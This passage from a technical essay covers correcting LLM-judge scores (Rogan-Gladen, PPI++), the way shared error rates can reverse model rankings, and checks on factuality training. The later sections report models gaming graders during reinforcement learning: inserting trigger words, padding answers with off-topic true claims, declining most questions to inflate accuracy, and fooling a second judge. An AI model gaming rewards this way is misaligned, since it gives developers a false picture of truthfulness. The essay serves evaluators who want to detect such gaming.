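In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues, a different team from the one that swapped references, give a confidence interval for the corrected score. It has to allow for chance in both the graded answers and the calibration set. With *n* graded answers, *m*₀ labeled answers that are false and *m*₁ that are true:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ ] / J²

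The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly so that the interval works for small samples.

Suppose the grader above gives a judged score of 54% on 1,000 answers, and we have 100 labels of each kind. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 51% to 57% and exclude the true score of 40%. The corrected interval runs from about 29% to 51%. Grading a million more answers would remove the first term of the formula but narrow the interval only to about 30% to 50%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. A weak grader increases the uncertainty, because dividing by a small J² magnifies every other source of error.

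Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals are wide, but in simulations with this grader, 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, they contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the point where the grader's two kinds of error cancel out.

Lee and colleagues also describe a case in which about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 0.1, or 10 points. The case is unusually favorable because the grader accepts 30% of the answers, the same share it would accept from a model that is always wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. Even then, their published formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels. For a model that is right half the time, narrowing the interval to 10 points with the same grader takes about 640 labels.

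People could instead label 384 of that model's answers, ignore the grader and get an interval of the same width. Correcting a judged score is therefore not always worthwhile. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, Lee and colleagues' result implies that both must exceed about 85% before correction can be more precise than using the same number of labels to score the answers directly, even if grading is free. At 90%, correction is more precise for models with true accuracies between about 17% and 83%. Outside that range, accuracy varies so little from sample to sample that a direct count is hard to improve on.

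Lee and colleagues tested seven graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, using votes from Chatbot Arena as the truth. None was good enough to beat the direct count. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another preference test. Both tests measure which answer people like, which is harder to predict than whether a name matches a reference, so graders of short factual answers should do better.

How an evaluator divides the labels matters a little. Errors on false answers add most to the variance when the model is often wrong and the grader's specificity is low. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot sample of about 10 true and 10 false answers, estimating the grader's error rates from it, and then setting the ratio:

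*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example with a score of 54%, this assigns about 119 of the 200 labels to false answers, and with unlimited grading the margin falls from 9.8 points to 9.3. Nobody knows which answers are false before labeling them, so meeting such a target may take extra labeling, and that work could easily outweigh the benefit of the half-point reduction.

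### Starting from the labels instead

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the people's labels and uses the grader only to refine them. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the share they find true is already an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. The grader marks both the sample and the remaining answers. If it accepts more of the sample than of the rest, the sample was probably a lucky draw, and the evaluator lowers the estimate:

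θ = labeled accuracy + λ × (share accepted among the unlabeled answers − share accepted in the labeled sample)

The original method sets λ to 1. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, pointed out that this can be worse than using the labels alone if the predictions are poor. Their version chooses λ from the data to make the variance as small as possible. For true-or-false verdicts, the best value is:

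λ = J × θ(1 − θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], divided by (1 + labeled answers / unlabeled answers)

When J is near zero, λ is too, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. This is why Angelopoulos and colleagues can describe their method as "essentially never worse" than using the labels alone or the original PPI.

Suppose people label 200 answers and find 88 true, or 44%. The grader accepts 80 of the true answers and 34 of the 112 false ones, for a total of 57% of the sample. It accepts 54% of another 10,000 unlabeled answers, so the 44% seems slightly too high. The best λ is about 0.6, which gives a corrected estimate of 44 − 0.6 × (57 − 54) = 42.2%.

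Converting each verdict into a probability that the answer is true gives the same figure. In the sample, 70% of the accepted answers (80 of 114) and 9% of the rejected ones (8 of 86) were true. If these rates hold for the unlabeled answers, of which the judge accepted 54%, their accuracy is 0.54 × 70% + 0.46 × 9%, or about 42%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this conversion to show why PPI++ works so well with true-or-false verdicts. The most efficient way to use the verdicts is to average the best available estimates of these probabilities, and PPI++ is equivalent to doing so in large samples.

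James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction equals the PPI++ formula with λ set to 1/J if the labels and error rates come from one calibration set. The methods therefore differ only in how much weight they give the grader. The table applies each method to the example and gives margins for a true accuracy of 40%, first with the grader above and then with one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95.

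| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin, J = 0.6 | Margin, J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 44.0% | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | about 0.6 | 42.2% | ±5.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| PPI | 1 | 41.0% | ±6.3 points | ±3.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 1.65 | 39.0% | ±9.4 points | ±3.5 points |

With the weaker grader, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than the human labels alone, while PPI++ with 200 human labels is as precise as about 300 human labels alone. With the better grader, all three methods are much more precise than the human labels alone, and they differ little from each other. Chen and colleagues prove that even plain PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

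This proof assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation. An evaluator who has a fresh random sample of one model's answers should use PPI++.

### When the labels come from other answers

Labels are expensive, so evaluators like to reuse them. The calibration set may be a year old, or its makers may have filled it with false answers to study the grader's mistakes. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen is the safer choice in such cases. It assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the old and new answers, but not that the same share of answers is true in both sets.

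PPI is biased when the calibration answers and the new answers differ in accuracy. Suppose 50% of a model's new answers are right but only 25% of the calibration answers are, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. The grader then accepts 60% of the new answers and 45% of the calibration answers. PPI with λ at 1 adds this 15-point difference to the calibration accuracy and gives 25 + 15 = 40%, which is too low. Rogan-Gladen divides the 15 points by 0.6 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and gives the correct 25 + 25 = 50%. Labeling more answers like those in the calibration set would make PPI's estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Lee and colleagues varied the calibration accuracy from 25% to 75% in a simulation and found that PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, while Rogan-Gladen wasn't.

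To compare ten models with 200 labels each, PPI++ needs 2,000 labels. If the grader's error rates were the same for all ten, Rogan-Gladen would need only the first 200, and each new model would need only grading. Replacing the grader requires no new labels under either method, since the new grader can mark the answers that people have already labeled.

Lee and colleagues base their assumption on evaluators using the same grader and prompt throughout. But error rates also depend on the kinds of mistakes a model makes. They acknowledge that length or style could affect verdicts, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, though this helps only if the evaluator knows which features matter.

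### How a comparison reverses

Suppose Model A is right 50% of the time and Model B 45%. The grader accepts true answers from both models at the same rate, but B's false answers are more convincing, so the grader catches a smaller share of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Judged accuracy | 0.50 | 0.625 |
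| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 0.50 | 0.45 |

B leads by 12.5 points on the raw scores. If the evaluator has labels only for A and applies A's error rates to both models, B's lead grows to almost 16 points. Correctly ranking A above B requires correcting B's score with B's own error rates.

Sharing one set of error rates can never fix a reversed comparison. The specificity terms cancel when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

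corrected difference = raw difference / J

As long as J is positive, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one and is larger in magnitude. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the correction undoes the shrinkage that an imperfect grader causes, as an evaluator would want. If the error rates differ, the correction enlarges the resulting mistake. It may also make the result look more trustworthy, because readers will assume that the correction has removed the grader's bias.

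Fiedler derives the size of the error. If an evaluator corrects a model's score with borrowed error rates, then in large samples:

bias = [θ × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

For Model B this is 0.55 × 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.21, the difference between 0.66 and 0.45. The formula also shows that a difference in sensitivity causes more error than an equal difference in specificity when a model is usually right, and less when it is usually wrong.

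A grader that agrees with the truth on most answers can still rank two models in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) points out that if the grader is wrong on 5% of answers, one model's score can be 5 points too high and another's 5 points too low. Without further assumptions, the evaluator can trust the ranking of two models only if their scores differ by more than 10 points. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and ranking them reliably would require the grader to agree with the truth on more than 99% of each model's answers.

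Dorner and colleagues also prove that a grader can reverse a whole ranking. This happens when questions have two possible answers, the grader marks responses by comparing them with its own answers, and the models being ranked are right wherever the grader is right. Any further question that one of these models gets right is one the grader gets wrong, so the model's score falls as it improves. In practice, better models miss some questions that the grader gets right. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

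### A reversal in real data

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The grader saw each question and a model's written reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler got the true label for every question by checking the model's letter against the answer key. He used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

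The shared correction used only Qwen's calibration labels, as if Qwen were an older model that people had already checked and Gemma were new. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the grader. The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the gaps don't always match the other columns exactly.

| Biology | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap |
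|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Judged accuracy | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 |
| PPI++ | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 |

Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The corrected difference had a 95% interval of −49.3 to −19.4 points, so an evaluator would have reported a large, statistically significant result in the wrong direction.

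The main cause was sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was poor for both models, at 39.5% and 34.8%. J was therefore 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing the raw gap of −0.127 by 0.38 gives almost exactly the shared correction's −0.330.

Using Gemma's own error rates removed the false confidence but produced an interval from −0.635 to +0.528, which covers nearly every possible result. When J is this low, small sampling errors become large errors in the estimate. Qwen's estimate was 14 points too low even though it used Qwen's own labels. Its judged score on the test questions was about 5 points below what the calibration error rates predicted, and dividing those 5 points by 0.38 accounts for most of the 14-point error.

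PPI++ estimated the gap in the right direction but at three times its true size, and its interval, from +0.059 to +0.237, narrowly excluded the true value. Doubling the number of labels moved the estimate only to +0.142, probably because Gemma happened to do unusually well, and Qwen unusually badly, on the calibration third. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the labeled answers, so the estimate is sensitive to which answers happen to be labeled.

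The next table gives the gap between Gemma and Qwen on three other subjects, again with Mistral Large.

| Subject | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Own-rate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Law | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |

PPI++ came closest to the true gap in math and engineering, and its intervals contained the true gap in all three subjects. In law, the raw gap was very close to the true one because the grader happened to overrate both models by almost the same amount. Both models were right on about a third of the law questions, and the grader scored both at about 70%.

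The second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the biology comparison, with a raw gap of −0.115 and a shared correction of −0.218. Although it belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, it scored the other one higher.

This study is a hard test for any correction. The graders had no reference answer, and a model can pick the right letter after faulty reasoning. A grader that rejected the reasoning would be following its instructions, but the study would count its verdict as an error, which may partly explain why J was so low. With a good reference and short answers, the danger is much smaller. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and the grader's sensitivity is near 98% for both, but its specificity is 99% for the first and 97% for the second. Using the first model's error rates to correct the second model's score then shifts that score by about one point, which matters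 if the models are one point apart but not if they are 10 points apart.

### Checking whether error rates can be shared

Lee and colleagues are right that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the share of true answers changes. Fiedler's results are consistent with this, but they show that the other condition, that the judge's error rates stay the same, can fail badly when the answers come from a different model. Reusing labels is easiest to defend for later batches of answers from the same model on the same kinds of question, and hardest to defend for a new model that may make new kinds of mistake.

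Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology the interval ran from −0.456 to −0.125, a clear warning against using the same error rates for both models. In math it ran from −0.253 to +0.016, which is compatible with no difference and with a very large one. Because that interval includes zero, an evaluator could have decided to share error rates, but the shared correction still gave the wrong model a confident lead in what was really a tie.

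The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labeling. An evaluator who has those labels can run PPI++ on each model without assuming equal error rates. Sharing makes sense mainly when a team will grade many later versions of models it has already checked, and even then a major new version needs a new labeled sample.

To compare two models, people should label both models' answers to the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both, so the shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. The interval for that difference should be calculated with each pair of answers kept together. Fiedler does this with the bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both models' answers to each one, and recalculates the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

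A published comparison should state which correction the evaluator used, whose labels it relied on, and the grader's error rates on each model, with intervals. If J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of searching for the estimator that gives the most favorable result.

### The limit on saving labels

PPI++ made 200 labels as useful as 300 in the earlier example. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on such gains. If a grader's verdicts on a model's answers are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers themselves, no unbiased correction can make a set of labels more useful than twice as many labels would be without the grader. In that case, an evaluator who needs 1,000 labels without the grader will still need at least 500 with it, however many answers the grader marks.

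The proof has two parts. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method that combines a random sample of labels with extra true-or-false verdicts has a lower variance than PPI++. With unlimited grading, PPI++ multiplies the value of each label by:

1 / (1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth. The paper shows that *r*² can't exceed one half when the grader is no more accurate than the model.

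Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader makes 100 mistakes in marking them, so both are 90% accurate. If the grader's mistakes are to accept all 100 false answers, it accepts every answer, and its verdicts carry no information. If it wrongly accepts 50 false answers and wrongly rejects 50 true ones, half its rejections are wrong, and 200 labels combined with its verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 250 labels alone. If it catches all 100 false answers but also rejects 100 true ones, the 200 labels are equivalent to 360. As models improve, false answers become rarer, so a grader must make fewer mistakes to be any help in counting them.

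Real graders can fall far short of the ceiling. In the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash for FACTS Grounding, people accepted 79% of the 320 responses and the grader agreed with them on 76%, so the theorem applies. With those counts, the formula gives a factor of only about 1.1, so adding unlimited verdicts from this grader to 200 human labels would be like having about 220 human labels.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the same factor for several models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. It stayed below two even when a strong grader marked somewhat weaker models. The exception was Llama 2 7B on MMLU, where the model was so much weaker than the graders that the theorem's condition didn't hold. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the grader or better.

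The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so one way around it is to accept a little bias in return for less variance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a model's failure rate and the grader's two error rates together. They use the labels to set a plausible range for each error rate and keep the estimates within it, so a few unlucky labels can't pull the result far off. This lowered the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Doing the same within groups of answers sorted by the grader's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

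The gains were largest when labels were scarce. Mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels, so the gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels. Shen and colleagues tested toxic comments and unsafe replies, not factual answers. A range that excludes the true error rate would also leave a bias that more grading can't remove.

A better grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by much more. In a more general version of the theorem, Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling for PPI++ rises from 2 to 20. A grader can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it is with a reliable reference. At the error rates Han and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 in their perovskite study, unlimited verdicts would multiply the value of each human label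 by about 1.5 without the reference answers and by about 30 with them.

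## Checking whether training raised truthfulness or only the score

Developers also use factuality graders to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The program doesn't check facts itself, so when the grader accepts a false answer, training reinforces it as it would a true one.

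A grader that is accurate on ordinary answers can become inaccurate on a model trained with its verdicts. Suppose a model is right half the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The model scores 55%. During training, the model learns to give a kind of wrong answer that the grader tends to mark as right, and specificity falls to 0.6. The score rises to 65%, but the model is still right half the time. Correcting both scores with the old error rates would increase the false gain from 10 points to 14.

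### How models learn a grader's mistakes

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately introduced errors into a grader and used it to train two small models. The models added and subtracted decimals, so a program could always compute the true answer. When the researchers flipped a fixed share of verdicts at random, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader.

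Final accuracy was lower when the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so training had little left to reinforce. With "python", the model learned to write what looked like code, followed by an invented result.

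The grader's error rate before training would not have predicted these results. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the right one. When it accepted them on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it made fewer errors before training, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Planted trigger words are easier to find than most real weaknesses, and sums don't test facts about the world. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' study of medical questions, which Gupta and Joshi review, comes closer to testing factuality. Its graders checked answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak grader had wrongly marked as met rose from 39% to 65%. A strong grader showed no such trend. Yet when other graders compared whole answers without the list, they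 still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. Accurate grading didn't make up for criteria that left out part of what makes an answer good.

### What one reward pays for

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long factual answers. They built the reward on VeriScore's claim counts. With *S* supported claims out of *T*:

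reward = *S* / (1 + *T*) + λ × log(1 + *S*) + μ × *W*

The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. *W* is 1 if a grader prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 in total.

The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. An answer with a single supported claim scores 0.50, while one with 20 supported claims and no errors scores 0.95. Adding a claim raises this term on average if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value.

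Suppose an answer has 27 claims, 12 of them supported, which is typical of the untrained model's biographies. The first term is 12/28, or 0.43. If the model adds ten unrelated true statements, the term rises to 22/38, or 0.58. That is a gain of 0.15, and with μ at 0.1 the answer can lose at most 0.1 for irrelevance, so the total score rises even if the relevance grader penalizes the padding. For an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, the same padding adds only 0.06, which the relevance term can outweigh.

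In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a model do this. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

*S* also counts the claims the grader accepts, whether or not they are true. Amatya and colleagues' audit found that VeriScore often rejects claims its search results support. A model trained on such verdicts may learn to leave out true details that are hard to confirm from a search snippet.

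The next table shows the results Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got with different rewards, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
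| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only precision raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that these answers included general true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term instead lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

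### How far the win rate settles the matter

The win rate is worth measuring because it revealed a problem that precision and claim counts did not show. It is also somewhat independent of training, since GPT-4o made the final comparisons, while the relevance grader in the reward was the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers calculated the final precision scores with the original VeriScore, which uses different models from their faster training version.

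But GPT-4o judged which answer was better overall, without reference answers, so a confident false detail could help an answer win. The reward also included a term for winning this kind of comparison, so the model was trained partly to raise its win rate. Different graders can also share preferences. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Liu and colleagues in which models trained against one grader also learned to fool a second, supposedly more reliable one, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

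The win rate also varied widely around its 54.4% average. It was 65.2% on one set of questions and 59.8% on biographies, but between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four. This suggests that the answers didn't get worse overall, but it doesn't show that they improved.

The large gain in precision is harder to dismiss, since unsupported claims fell by half while supported ones increased. But it was still measured using web searches and model verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that no one checked the answers by hand, and cite a cost of about $4 per response. At that price, checking 100 answers from each of two models would cost about $800, which is little compared with the cost of training on 40 high-end GPUs, as they did.

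### Repeating five training methods

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others. They call it FactGRPO, after the training algorithm. The others work as follows:

- FLAME first trains a model on its own answers to factual questions, then on pairs of answers ranked by precision.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, according to how well they score on a claim-by-claim check.
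- KnowRL rewards short answers with 2 points if they are correct, 1 point for declining and −1 if they are wrong, along with points for format and for true statements in the reasoning.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows each answer, adds this estimate to the prompt, and rewards the model partly for behaving accordingly.

None of the published results reproduced in full. FLAME's training improved the factuality of biographies by 2.6 points, compared with the published 5.6. FLAME also reported no loss of helpfulness, with a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training, but the reproduction's win rate was 37.7%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, while a version that Amatya and colleagues trained without part of the original data scored 2.6 points lower.

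The team then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the results on the same four tasks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA ask for short answers. The other two ask for biographies and for long answers to general questions.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: claims per answer | Biographies: precision | General questions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
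| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

None of the methods substantially beat the untrained model. With irrelevant claims removed, FactGRPO's F1 at K on biographies was 0.342, against 0.325 for the untrained model, a small but statistically significant difference. Several other figures in the table look like improvements only when read without the neighboring columns.

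In 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at least one supported claim had nothing to do with the person. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, one version of the model said it had no information and described the Shaolin Temple in China instead. This answer scored 0.84 on the first term of the reward and 0 for relevance. Across the biographies, the reward rose with the number of supported but off-topic claims.

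It is less clear that training caused the padding in this experiment, because the relevance check removed fewer supported claims per biography from FactGRPO's answers (about 1.1) than from the untrained model's (about 1.4). The reproduction therefore shows that the reward favors padding, but the falling win rates in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' longer runs are better evidence that models respond to that incentive.

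FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it wrote almost nothing. Its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. The average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during the first stage of training, when the model learned from short answers to quiz-like questions, and stayed at 3 during reinforcement learning. The training data therefore changed the score before the reward had any effect.

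KnowRL's correctness reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Declining therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds, which on SimpleQA is nearly always. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that its score had risen from 2.00% to 5.71% after training, roughly as published. But the score counted only the questions the model answered. The share it declined had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

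Wrong answers also fell from about 440 to 33, which many users would welcome. But training didn't add knowledge, and there is little sign that it taught the model which questions it could answer. If the model had chosen its 35 attempts at random, it would have got about 0.7 right on average, so the two it did get right could be luck.

FLAME shows a milder version of this in the shared test. Its accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because it declined more often while getting about as many right. FactGRPO instead answered far more questions, which raised its overall accuracy and its F, but the share of questions it got wrong rose from about 15% to 53%.

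### How much the failed reproductions prove

The five methods may still work despite these results. Amatya and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained only a small set of added weights, and ran each method once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They also cut the training budgets. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about 11% of the original, and its reward hardly changed. The first short run raised precision on biographies from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a rise from 25.9% to 47.1% in the method's original setting.

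Some of the runs failed to raise even the reward they were trained on. When the team scored every model's answers with every method's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher on FLAME's reward than FLAME's own did. If training didn't improve a model on its own reward, its results are weak evidence about whether that reward would lead to more truthful answers. The reproduction is stronger evidence about how scores can mislead than about what these methods can achieve at full scale.

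### Gains measured without a model as grader

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain that depends less on graders. The reward in training was 1 if a grader found no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. One of the tests was GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where a program compares the model's choice with the answer key. Training lowered the number of wrong answers on it by 21.7%. The model could not have improved this score by fooling a grader, although the answer key could contain errors.

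The model was allowed to reply "I don't know", and the reward scores that reply as highly as a correct answer because neither contradicts the documents. Only a penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the trained model from declining every question. The researchers therefore also told the model to make its best guess every time, and its accuracy stayed about the same as before training. Training apparently preserved the model's knowledge while reducing its false statements, which is a real gain in truthfulness.

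They also trained the same model with VeriScore as the reward. This reduced false claims in long answers less than the all-or-nothing reward did, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. The models trained with the all-or-nothing reward kept nearly all their correct claims, so shorter or emptier answers don't explain the improvement. However, a model graded the long answers, so the long-answer result is less certain than the GPQA figure.

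Newer work still relies heavily on graders. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA from 30.4% to 45.4%. GPT-4o graded these answers and had also extracted the claims for the training reward, though another program verified those claims. In the same paper, training on the same data with rewards only for format and correct final answers raised the score to 42.6%, so checking the reasoning claim by claim accounted for about 3 of the 15 points.

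### Checks before and after training

An evaluator has to prepare for most of these problems before training starts. The first step is to set aside a private reference set that shares no questions with the training data, along with a grader and an evidence source that the training reward won't use. People should also label a sample of the original model's answers. The evaluator must not use the reserved grader to choose between saved versions of the model, because picking the version it scores highest is a form of training on it.

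| How the score can rise | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model declines more questions | Counts of correct, wrong and declined answers, and accuracy when the model has to guess |
| Answers get shorter | Supported and total claims per answer, and the number of answers with no claims |
| Answers include true but irrelevant claims | The share of claims that address the question, checked partly by hand |
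| Claims suit one grader or one source of evidence | Scores from the reserved grader and evidence source |
| The model has memorized test answers | Results on the private reference set |
| The grader misses more false answers | New human labels on the trained model's answers |

Each count should appear next to the same count for the original model. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, reports 10% fewer hallucinations, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also measures whether the trained model simply made fewer claims.

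A gain that appears with both graders and both evidence sources is more credible than one that appears only with the training set-up. If the gain disappears with the second source, the evaluator needs to find out which source was wrong, because changing the source can reorder models even when none of them exploits a source's errors. Agreement between the two graders can't rule out a mistake they share.

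An evaluator needs new labels to tell whether training raised truthfulness or only the score. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) shows how much a grader's reliability can depend on the way a model was trained. Two people and a grader judged claims from two models, one trained with a technique that protects private data. The grader's kappa with the two people was 0.49 and 0.48 for the ordinary model, but 0.23 and 0.34 for the other. The people agreed with each other more on the second model's claims, so the grader's kappa probably didn't fall because those claims were harder to judge. Kappa also depends on the proportion of claims that are true, so an evaluator should compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity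 instead.

The people labeling the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them. With 100 false answers from each model and a specificity near 80%, a change in specificity of less than about 11 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. If half the answers are false, an 11-point drop would raise the score by more than 5 points, so a sample this small can miss a drop large enough to explain a small gain. For small gains, the evaluator should rely on the labeled accuracy, refined with PPI++.

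If the labels show that the score rose and accuracy didn't, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version or add true labels to the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that stopping early and mixing in a few true labels each helped when models began to exploit a grader's judgments. The number of labels needed depends on the grader's error. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the perfect grader on one step in ten was mostly enough when the faulty grader had only stalled progress. When the fault made accuracy collapse, they had to use it on every second step.
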